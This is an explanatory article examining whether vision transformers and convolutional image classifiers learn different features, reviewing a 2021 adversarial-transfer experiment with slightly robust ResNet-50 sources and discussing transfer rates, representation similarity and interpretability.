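# Do transformer and convolutional image classifiers learn different features? The evidence from adversarial transfer

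## What are features, adversarial examples and transfer?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "rabbit" or "airliner". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that control these steps, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. The two main designs are convolutional networks (CNNs), which became the standard after 2012, and vision transformers, which joined them in 2020. Both reach similar accuracy on the same photographs, but that doesn't show whether they use the same information in each photograph.

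One way to test whether transformers and CNNs learn different features is to use adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that alterations computed to make an ordinary CNN choose a particular wrong label almost never made transformers choose that label. They inferred that the features of the two families are "largely different". Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what a feature is and on what an alteration needs in order to transfer from one network to another.

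### From pixels to a label

Most experiments on this subject use ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. Networks usually receive each image as a 224×224 grid of pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

A CNN processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small square of weights, often 3×3. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called a map. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the CNN used as the source of most attacks discussed below. ResNet-50's first layer applies 64 filters of 7×7 and produces maps of 112×112. Sixteen blocks of three layers each follow, and the maps shrink to 7×7 while their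 number grows to 2,048. Each block adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes such deep networks easier to train. Finally, the network averages each map into a single number, and a last layer converts the 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer, ViT, cuts an image into square patches. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model), and the network adds a learned position vector because attention alone ignores where a patch was. The network also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence. The sequence then passes through a series of blocks, twelve in ViT-Base, each with an attention step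 followed by a small network that processes every patch separately. In the attention step, every patch produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value flows into the first. A patch can therefore use information from the opposite corner of the image in the first block, whereas in a CNN, information from opposite corners is combined only after many layers. After the last block, the class token represents the whole image, and a final layer computes the class scores from it.

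The design of a ViT builds in very little about two-dimensional space, so the model has to learn the rest in training. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, the first ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. They matched or beat the ResNets after training on 14 to 300 million images. Transformers are therefore usually trained differently from CNNs, which complicates comparisons between the two families.

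Hybrid transformers make the distinction even less clear. *LeViT* (Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2021) put four layers of 3×3 convolutions before the attention blocks and shrank the maps from stage to stage, as a CNN does. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (Hassani, Walton and colleagues, 2021) introduced CCT, which uses convolutional layers instead of cutting the image into patches. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) set ten of the twelve attention layers to behave like convolutions at the start of training and gave each attention head a gate through which training could undo this. Even the original ViT uses a form of convolution. As Graham and colleagues point out, its patch step amounts to a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, and in a trained transformer these first filters look much like those of a CNN. Two of the four transformers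 in the 2021 experiment, LeViT and CCT, were hybrids.

### Features, and three ways in which they can differ

A feature, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it, is a function f from images to real numbers. Average brightness qualifies, and so does a function that measures how furry a picture is. Springer and colleagues narrow this to the features that a network computes in its representation layer, the last layer before the classifier: 2,048 of them in ResNet-50, 768 in ViT-Base. The classifier does nothing more than weigh them up. The score of class k for an image x is

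score_k(x) = b_k + Σ_i w_ki · f_i(x),

where the f_i are the features, w_ki is the weight of feature i for class k, and b_k is a constant.

A feature in this sense belongs to one network, but two networks can respond to the same thing in an image. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call this a "pattern", which is a set of images, such as all those that contain a stop sign. Two networks have overlapping features when the patterns that change the features of one also change the features of the other. This definition is convenient because it doesn't require matching individual neurons, but it is loose because it doesn't specify how much the second network's features must change, or in which direction. The overlap also need not be mutual. Every pattern that changes the features of a network with few features might also change those of a network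 with many, but not the other way around.

Two networks can have "different features" in at least three senses. The simplest is that they detect different patterns. For example, one network might have a feature that responds to fur texture while the other has none. Or both might detect fur and ear shape, but the first gives fur much more weight than the second does. Altering the fur then changes the first network's label but has little effect on the second's. Finally, the networks might detect the same patterns and give them the same importance, but represent them in different internal formats.

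Two networks can represent the same features in different formats and still compute the same score. Suppose network A has one neuron for fur, f₁, and one for ears, f₂, and its score for "cat" is 3f₁ + f₂. Network B has the neurons g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2, which are the same pair of numbers after a 45-degree rotation and a reflection. No neuron of B corresponds to fur or to ears, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would find no match between the networks. But if B uses the weights 2√2 and √2, its score is 2√2·g₁ + √2·g₂ = 3f₁ + f₂, exactly the same as A's. Every image that fools A therefore also fools B, and a transfer experiment would find no difference between them.

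This happens in practice, at least in small language models, where *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that two training runs with different random starting points arrive at the same features up to a rotation. Researchers disagree about how much reformatting to ignore, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues describe in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Most similarity measures ignore the order of the neurons. Some researchers would also ignore any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could reverse it. Others object that this ignores too much, because practically any two representations count as the same when they have more neurons than there are test images.

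### Adversarial examples and transfer

Take an image x with the correct label y, and a network F that assigns labels. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that has a prescribed effect on F while the change δ stays within a perturbation budget B:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ B.

The expression on the left, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget is 16/255, which means that each colour value may move by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The prescribed effect distinguishes three kinds of attack:

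- An untargeted attack succeeds when F(x + δ) ≠ y. Any wrong label will do.
- A class-targeted attack succeeds when F(x + δ) = t, for one wrong class t picked in advance.
- A representation-targeted attack takes a second image x′ and makes the features of x + δ as close as possible to those of x′, that is, it minimises the distance ‖F_rep(x′) − F_rep(x + δ)‖₂, where F_rep is the output of the representation layer.

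Some of these demands are much stricter than others. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while a class-targeted attack needs one particular class. A representation-targeted attack on ResNet-50 tries to match 2,048 numbers to their target values at once.

The attacker finds δ by following the source's gradient. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and its gradient with respect to the image shows whether a small increase in each of the 150,528 pixel values would raise or lower that loss. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that helps the attack, trims any change that exceeds the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the power of such tiny steps to the near-linearity of networks. For example, with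 pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a linear score whose weights average only 0.001 in size shifts by more than 9 if all 150,528 values move by 16/255 in the right directions.

The source is the network whose gradient the attacker follows. An image transfers if it also has the intended effect on another network, the destination, that was not used to make it. The transfer rate is the share of images that transfer. For example, if the destination assigns the label t to 40 of 1,000 class-targeted images, the rate is 4%. Representation-targeted attacks have no such yes-or-no outcome, so researchers measure how closely the destination's features for x + δ resemble its features for x′.

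Researchers were surprised that adversarial examples transfer at all. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of them also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. The paper counted any misclassification as a success. Examples designed to produce a specific wrong class transfer much less readily, but Springer and colleagues consider them better for comparing networks. If a second network outputs the class the attacker chose, the two networks probably draw on similar information and use it in a similar way, whereas any other wrong label may only mean that the second network no longer recognizes the correct class.

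### Robust networks and robust features

Some networks withstand such attacks because of how they were trained. In adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast as a problem with two nested parts, the inner part looks for the change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images so changed:

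min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. ε is the network's robustness level. When ε = 0, the inner search can't change the image, so this is just ordinary training.

The ready-made source networks used in 2021 come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which trained ResNet-50 at ten robustness levels. "Transfer" in that title means reusing a trained network for a new task, not adversarial transfer. Robustness reduces accuracy, but only slightly at low levels. The standard ResNet-50 classifies 75.80% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.78% at ε = 0.1, 70.43% at ε = 1 and 56.13% at ε = 5. The "slightly robust" networks are those with ε between roughly 0.03 and 1.

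The robustness level of a network and the perturbation budget of an attack are easy to confuse, especially because Springer and colleagues write ε for both. The budget B limits the change to each pixel value separately. The robustness level ε, in these networks, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An attack that changes every value of a 224×224 image by the full 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 24, more than 240 times a robustness level of 0.1. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, would move each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. A slightly robust network is therefore far from able to resist the attacks in these experiments, and it differs from a standard network in the features it learned from training against such small changes.

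Ilyas and colleagues supply the vocabulary for such features. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robust if a correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose that an ear-shape feature and a fine-grain feature both have an average correlation of 0.5 with the label, and that the worst permitted change lowers the first to 0.4 and the second to −0.6. The two features are equally good evidence on ordinary photographs, so nothing in ordinary training favors either. Under attack, the fine-grain feature points to the wrong class. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the size of the permitted change, ε, so the same feature can be robust at ε =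 0.1 and non-robust at ε = 3.

Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain transfer. Networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that flips such a feature in one network also flips it in another. If so, a failure to transfer would suggest that the networks learned different features. But they concede that adversarial examples can also arise in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data. There is little reason to expect these to transfer, even between closely related networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in any general sense.

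### What is at stake for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes internally. It studies one network at a time and takes considerable effort, so its results are much more useful if they also apply to other networks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether separately trained networks converge on features that match one to one, or on groups of features that span the same space. In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.

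The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak and strong forms of the universality hypothesis. Under weak universality, networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computations but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, they also share the encoding. Detailed findings, and the tools built on them, could carry over from one network to another with little adjustment only if the strong form holds. The distinction also matters when judging apparent counterexamples. An earlier study concluded that small networks trained on the same arithmetic task learned entirely unrelated circuits, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the case and found representations with equivalent geometry.

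Recent work suggests that vision models share many features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke the representations of 162 networks down into interpretable dimensions and found that many recurred across very different architectures, though networks from Taskonomy, a collection trained for tasks such as depth estimation, scored uniformly low. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) found that a few hundred shared features per pair of large vision models were enough to reproduce 89 to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both. Neither result rules out a sizeable set of features specific to one architecture family, and the 2021 inference is about those features.

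*Zoom In* drew its examples mostly from a CNN, and whether its findings apply to transformers depends on which of the three kinds of difference exists. If transformers store the same patterns in another format, the findings would apply after a suitable translation. If they weight the same patterns differently, the list of features would still hold, but the account of which ones determine a decision would not. Researchers would need to start a new list only if transformers detect different patterns, in which case the two families should also be prone to different errors.

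## What did the 2021 experiment find?

Springer and colleagues varied the source network, whereas earlier work on class-targeted attacks had mostly tried to improve the attack. They made adversarial images with each of ten ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained at robustness levels from 0 to 5, seven of them between 0.01 and 1. Their main result was that images from slightly robust sources transfer far better. The claim about transformers and CNNs is a by-product, based on how badly images from the standard network (ε = 0) transferred in the same comparison.

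### How the experiment worked

Springer and colleagues drew 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one per class. They randomly assigned each image a wrong class as its target, using each class once. The attack altered each image over 300 steps, within a limit of 16/255, to make the source network choose the target class. At every step it randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image before computing the gradient, blurred the gradient slightly, and kept some momentum from earlier steps. Attackers use these techniques because an alteration that fools one network only with an exact arrangement of pixels seldom fools another.

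The destinations included eight CNNs from Keras, a software library that supplies trained networks: Xception, VGG16, ResNet50V2, InceptionV3, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121, NASNetLarge and EfficientNet-B4. The transformers in the paper's tables are ViT and CLIP, while the hybrids LeViT and CCT appear only in graphs. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, not from class labels. It classifies an image by turning the image and each class name into vectors and picking the name whose vector is closest to the image's. The experiment's version processes images with a ViT that uses 32×32-pixel patches.

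An altered image counted as a success if the destination network gave it the target label, even if it would have done so before the alteration. This hardly inflates the success rates. A network that misclassifies 25% of images spreads those errors over 999 wrong classes, so it would give a randomly chosen target label to only about one unaltered image in 4,000.

### Class-targeted attacks

Springer and colleagues tried three loss functions. The strongest one for the standard source was the logit loss, which simply pushes up the class score of the target. With it they measured these transfer rates, in percent:

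| Destination | Type | Source ε = 0 | Source ε = 0.1 | Source ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNetLarge | CNN | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Xception | CNN | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| InceptionV3 | CNN | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| VGG16 | CNN | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CNN | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | CNN | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| ResNet50V2 | CNN | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
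| ViT | transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | transformer | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Of the 1,000 adversarial images made with the standard source model, 39 made ViT predict the chosen class and four made CLIP do so. Sampling error is about ±1 percentage point for ViT and ±2 for ResNet50V2, so the choice of images doesn't explain the gap between their success rates. But rates also vary widely among the CNNs, and DenseNet-121's is five times ResNet50V2's.

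These rates depend heavily on the attack's loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the standard source reached only 0.8% on ViT and 0.1% on CLIP, but also only 4.6% on ResNet50V2 and 10.4% on Xception. Switching to the logit loss multiplied the rates by roughly two to six, depending on the destination, even though the networks and their features were the same. A low rate therefore reflects the attack as well as the networks, and attacks have improved since 2021. The ranking was more stable than the rates, with ViT and CLIP last under all three losses.

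Slight robustness in the source changed the picture. At ε = 0.1 the rate for ViT rose from 3.9% to 33.4%, and at ε = 1 it reached 36.0%. CLIP went from 0.4% to 11.2% and then 26.7%. The CNNs gained too, but they peaked at about ε = 0.1, while the two transformers did better with a more robust source. Much of the gap closed as a result. ViT's rate was about a quarter of the lowest CNN's at ε = 0 and about three quarters of it at ε = 1. (The logit loss was no longer the best choice for most CNNs by then. Cross-entropy beat it on seven of the eight, though not on ViT or CLIP.)

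The source models at ε = 0 and ε = 1 are both ResNet-50s, with the same layers and the same small filters. They differ only in their training and the resulting weights. So the poor transfer of adversarial examples from the standard ResNet-50 to ViT isn't an inevitable result of convolution.

Springer and colleagues also tested the images on five CNNs with a robustness level of 3, including a VGG16 and a MobileNetV2. Images from the standard ResNet-50 did not transfer to these networks, even though the alterations were larger than those the networks had been trained to resist. Images from more robust sources transferred much better. The attack therefore failed between CNNs too, and its success varied with how the networks were trained. If the failure on ViT is a sign that the networks learned different features, then so is this failure between CNNs.

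### What the paper infers

Springer and colleagues take the standard source's near-zero transfer rates to suggest that transformers and non-robust CNNs learn "largely different" features. They limit this claim to non-robust CNNs. If applied to CNNs in general, it would conflict with the paper's own results at ε = 0.1 and above.

The paper's central hypothesis is that, of all the classifiers between standard and highly robust, the slightly robust ones have the most "universal" features, which tend to overlap with those of other classifiers trained on the same dataset. A network's features are universal only with respect to a given group of destination networks, and its representations must transfer to every network in that group. Springer and colleagues claim this for the non-robust networks they tested and for the representation layer, and they leave the earlier layers to future work. They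 go further in one place, describing the features as useful to every network trained on the same task, "regardless of architecture and exact training objective". Tests on ten destination networks can't establish that. CLIP also fits the definition awkwardly, since it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels.

Class-targeted rates alone are not enough to test the hypothesis, because an attack might change the label a destination network assigns by disturbing many shared features or only a few especially vulnerable ones. Springer and colleagues examined the networks' representations to tell these cases apart.

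### The representation-targeted test

The experiment used 10 target images and 990 starting images, all from different classes. It ran a representation-targeted attack on every combination of target and starting image, within the same budget as before, which gave 9,900 pairs per source network. The source network's representations of the two images in each pair are similar, although the images look quite different to a person. If the destination network relies on the same features, its representations of the two images should also be similar.

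The measure of similarity is the cosine between the two representation vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. These are the averages over the 9,900 pairs for four of the ten sources:

| Destination | Source ε = 0 | Source ε = 0.1 | Source ε = 1 | Source ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
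| InceptionV3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.431 | 0.517 | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |

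Along each row, the similarity rises with slight robustness and falls again as the source becomes highly robust. This pattern holds for all ten destinations, as the hypothesis predicts. Springer and colleagues checked it with t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together on a plane. With slightly robust sources, the altered images clustered around their targets in every destination. With the standard source, they clustered clearly only in DenseNet-121.

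The numbers fit the claim about transformers much less well when compared down the columns. With the standard source, the cosine is 0.066 for ViT and 0.085 for EfficientNet-B4, a CNN. If these cosines measure feature overlap, the standard ResNet-50 shares about as little with EfficientNet-B4 as with ViT. Yet class-targeted images succeeded about ten times as often against EfficientNet-B4 as against ViT (39.6% versus 3.9%). Those attacks may have exploited a few vulnerable features, which is how Springer and colleagues explain the limited success of standard sources in general. If so, the difference in success rates may depend on those few features and be weak evidence about the rest.

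CLIP, by contrast, has a higher cosine than its class-targeted rate would suggest. Its 0.529 is higher than the cosines of six of the eight CNNs, including Xception, whose class-targeted rate was more than a hundred times CLIP's. Across all ten destinations, the rank correlation between the class-targeted rates and the cosines from the standard source is only about 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few networks. Excluding CLIP raises the correlation to about 0.77.

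The most likely reason for CLIP's high score is that its representations of any two images are already fairly similar before an attack. Springer and colleagues don't report the cosine between the target and the unaltered starting image, so there is no baseline to subtract. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned pictures, and found an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of images in CLIP's image encoder. With that as the baseline, the attack raised the similarity in CLIP by only about 0.06. The average they found in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet was 0.56. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average of around 0.3 for CLIP on MSCOCO, which would make the increase about 0.23. Neither CLIP average comes from the ImageNet pairs used in the attack. But the t-SNE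 plots also show that CLIP's representations did not gather tightly around the targets when the source was a standard network, which suggests that much of the 0.529 similarity was there before the attack.

ViT starts from a much lower level. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) measured the average cosine between random pairs of ImageNet representations and found it low in every layer of ViT. It was also low in EfficientNet, although they compared its full maps rather than the averages that feed the classifier. A score of 0.2 may therefore mean a real change in ViT or EfficientNet-B4, even though 0.5 may mean almost none in CLIP. The activation function also affects the score, because many CNNs use one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and vectors without negative entries cannot have a cosine below zero.

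If an attack never makes two images look less alike on average, the baseline for a destination can be no higher than the lowest score in its row. That is 0.066 for ViT, 0.271 for NASNetLarge and 0.584 for DenseNet-121. The best source for ViT scored 0.206 at ε = 0.25 and 0.5, so it added at least 0.14 to the baseline, compared with at least 0.09 for MobileNetV2. The lower bound is therefore higher for a transformer than for a CNN. The true increases could be larger for both, but there is no evidence here of a clean division between the two families.

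The standard source did poorly on both the convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2) and the transformers (ViT and CLIP). On all five, its score was at best barely better than that of the source at ε = 5.

Springer and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. Here ViT does score well below the CNNs. From the standard source it scores 0.269, while the lowest CNN, again EfficientNet-B4, scores 0.483 and the others score between 0.609 and 0.736. ViT's highest score from any source is 0.375, at ε = 0.03. These results are better evidence of a gap between ResNet-50 and ViT than the ImageNet scores, though the baseline is missing here too. That problem can be serious, as the results for CLIP show. CLIP has the highest score of all ten destinations, but its score stays between 0.755 and 0.773 whatever the source, so we can learn very little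 from it about which features CLIP shares with the source.

### Few shared features among CNNs as well

In their conclusion, Springer and colleagues look beyond transformers and write that different non-robust networks, even ones with similar convolutional architectures, "do not necessarily have many features that substantially overlap". Their results include an example. ResNet50V2 is a revised ResNet-50 that performs the operations within each block in a different order. It is the closest to the source in architecture of the eight CNNs, yet it has the lowest class-targeted rate, while DenseNet-121, with a different pattern of connections, has the highest.

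This weakens the claim about transformers in particular. If a standard ResNet-50 shares few features even with ResNet50V2, it may share few with ViT for reasons other than ViT being a transformer. To show that the architecture family matters, the difference between families would have to exceed the ordinary difference between two separately trained networks. The class-targeted rates offer some evidence of this, since the two transformers rank in the last two of ten places, which would happen once in 45 cases if the order were random. But ViT and CLIP are hardly independent examples, because CLIP contains a ViT, and both differ from the CNNs in more than architecture.

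Researchers disagree about how much standard CNNs have in common. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022), which shares two of the 2021 paper's three authors, examined this using image inversion. Like the representation-targeted attack, this method alters an image from another class until a network represents it almost exactly as it represents a chosen target, which introduces mainly the features that network uses. On these images, different architectures were significantly less similar than researchers had commonly assumed, and their similarity increased with robustness. The overlap between robust and non-robust networks was also asymmetric.

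*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether changes to an image that leave one network's representation unchanged also leave another's unchanged. On CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18s and ResNet-34s had a high proportion of such changes in common. Closely related CNNs can therefore be quite similar, at least on small images and by this measure, so the poor result for ResNet50V2 on ImageNet looks less like a general rule.

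Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the link between robustness and similarity with four measures of representational similarity. On ImageNet, where they used the CNNs of Salman and colleagues, representations became more alike on all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend with ordinary images, though the trend held everywhere with inverted images. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, robust networks predicted the same label as one another less often than standard networks did.

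Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced the classifiers of robust networks with new ones trained on the same representations, the networks agreed more often than before, and more often than standard networks with their original classifiers. The 2021 experiment's hypothesis is about the representation layer, but the success of a class-targeted image also depends on the destination network's classifier. Two networks can have very similar features and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. A rate of 0.4% on CLIP, which doesn't have a classifier of the usual kind, could arise partly in the final classification step.

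### One source and ten borrowed destinations

All the attacks came from one architecture, ResNet-50. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Training robust ImageNet networks is expensive, so they used ones that others had already trained. The experiment therefore compares ResNet-50 with ViT and with CLIP, and can't show whether attacks from a standard DenseNet or EfficientNet would have failed on ViT to the same degree.

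Springer and colleagues also used the destination models as published, and nobody had matched their training recipes. The CNNs came from Keras, the ViT from a separate public collection, and CLIP from its developers. CLIP learned from a web-scale collection of captioned images, and public ViT weights can involve far more data than ImageNet. For example, the ViT described on Hugging Face's *vit base patch32 384* page trained on 14 million images in 21,000 classes before its final training on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison has the same weakness. They started from ViT weights that others had trained and adapted them for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), while the CNN destinations started from ImageNet weights and got 20. An unusually low score for ViT could therefore come from its data or training as easily as from attention.

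Image size is a smaller complication. Some destinations expect larger images than the source does, so Springer and colleagues resized the adversarial images by linear interpolation, which computes new pixels as weighted averages of their neighbors. This can smooth away part of a finely tuned alteration, but it probably isn't the main cause of the failures. The standard source reached 60.3% on NASNetLarge even though the images had to be resized to 331×331 pixels. The rate was 0.4% on CLIP's ViT, which takes 224×224 images, the same size as ResNet-50's.

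The experiment's most serious gap is that it made no adversarial images with a transformer. If the two families have different features, images made with one standard ViT should steer other transformers much more reliably than images made with ResNet-50 do. If the ViT images also fail on other transformers, poor transfer is common between standard networks, and the 3.9% for ViT is weak evidence about its family.

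## What can a failed transfer tell us about features?

Springer and colleagues infer shared features when transfer succeeds and different features when it fails. These inferences need different assumptions. A class-targeted image is unlikely to succeed unless the destination model responds to the altered pattern. It can fail because the model doesn't respond to the pattern, because it responds too weakly, or because the alteration raises a third class's score even more.

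### A linear example

A single-layer network is enough to show the problem. Its score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so each input acts as a feature. Suppose the source network has a weight of 1 on each of ten inputs and 0 on all others. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1, and a network's label flips when its score moves by at least 0.8. The best attack raises each of the ten inputs by 0.1, which moves the source's score by 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 and flips its label.

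The table shows how the same alteration affects three target networks that also need a movement of 0.8. The cosine here is between the source network's weights and each target network's weights.

| Destination's weights | Cosine with source | Movement under the source's attack | Movement under its own best attack | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the same ten inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | fails |
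| 5 on two of the ten inputs | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 | succeeds |
| 1 on ten other inputs | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | fails |

The network with weights of 0.5 has exactly the source's features, yet the attack fails on it. Halving the weights has the same effect as keeping them at 1 and requiring a movement of 1.6. The attack succeeds on the network with weights of 5, although that network uses only two of the source's ten features. Its cosine with the source is (5 + 5)/(√10 × √50), or about 0.45. Only the failure in the last row has the cause assumed in the 2021 inference.

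Two checks separate the failures. The first is to attack each network directly. A direct attack moves the last network by 1.0 and flips it, but no attack within the budget can flip the network with weights of 0.5. The second is to raise the budget. At 0.16 per input, the source's attack moves the network with weights of 0.5 by 0.8 and flips it, but it doesn't move the last network at any budget.

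Transfer also depends on direction. An attack made with the two-input network changes only those two inputs, which moves the original source by only 0.2. Transfer between these two networks therefore succeeds one way and fails the other, even though the cosine is 0.45 in both directions. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 306 ordered pairs of ImageNet networks and found the same asymmetry in real CNNs. For example, adversarial images transferred readily from VGG16 to Inception-v2 but poorly from Inception-v2 to VGG. A transfer rate in one direction therefore doesn't measure how similar two networks are.

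Unlike in the example, a deep network's effective weights on the pixels change as the image changes. An alteration can therefore stop working on the destination network partway through, even if the two networks agree closely at the start.

### One chosen class among a thousand

Class-targeted success is strong evidence of shared features because confusion alone would rarely produce it. A destination model that merely failed to recognize a picture would assign it to a randomly chosen target class about once in a thousand times. Shared features are the obvious explanation for a rate of several percent.

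Untargeted success is weaker evidence, but it still has some value. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five CNNs (ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. After the photographs were attacked using one network, the others classified only 5 to 39% of them correctly, compared with 67 to 86% when random noise of about the same size was added instead. So the attacks disturbed something the networks had in common that noise mostly didn't affect.

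With class-targeted attacks, the same networks looked almost unrelated. Liu and colleagues picked a target for each photograph by hand, far in meaning from the true class, and between 0 and 4% of the images transferred, depending on the pair. Images from ResNet-50 reached ResNet-152 4% of the time. That is practically the rate at which the standard ResNet-50 reached ViT in 2021, and here the two networks differ mainly in their number of layers. (The attack was cruder in 2016, but the alterations were larger. A typical pixel value moved by about 23 brightness steps, more than the usual budget of 16 allows.)

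Another result from Liu and colleagues is evidence against the implication that ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 share few features, though Springer and colleagues could accept that implication, since they found little overlap between standard CNNs too. Liu and colleagues also attacked four networks at once and tried the images on the fifth. When ResNet-50 was the fifth network, it chose the target class for 46% of the images. GoogLeNet, the least responsive of the five, still did so for 11%. When they attacked the four networks other than ResNet-50 one at a time, with alterations of about the same size, the rates for ResNet-50 were between 0 and 2%. Patterns that push all five CNNs toward the same class must therefore exist, and the attacks on single networks mostly missed them.

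A class-targeted attack can also fail when most of its effect carries over, because the target class has to score higher than every other class. Suppose the destination model scores a photograph of a cat at 10 for "cat", 3 for "foxhound" and 2 for the target, "beagle". The attack lowers "cat" to 6 and raises "beagle" to 9. But foxhounds share most of their features with beagles, so "foxhound" rises to 9.5, the highest score. The attack counts as a failure even though it added seven points to the target's score.

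Competition of this kind should be worst when the classes resemble one another. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) used a dataset of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. When class-targeted images made with a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the two models gave the same wrong label in only 6 to 10% of cases.

When the attacker doesn't choose the class, networks agree surprisingly often on the wrong label. Liu and colleagues made untargeted images with VGG-16 and found that, among those that fooled both networks in a given pair, the two gave the same wrong label to 13 to 40%. Part of this agreement comes from a few labels that networks often give to damaged pictures. Both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 labeled 12% of the images "jigsaw puzzle". But if the two networks had used that label independently, they would have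 agreed on it for only 1 or 2% of the images, and they gave the same wrong label to 40%.

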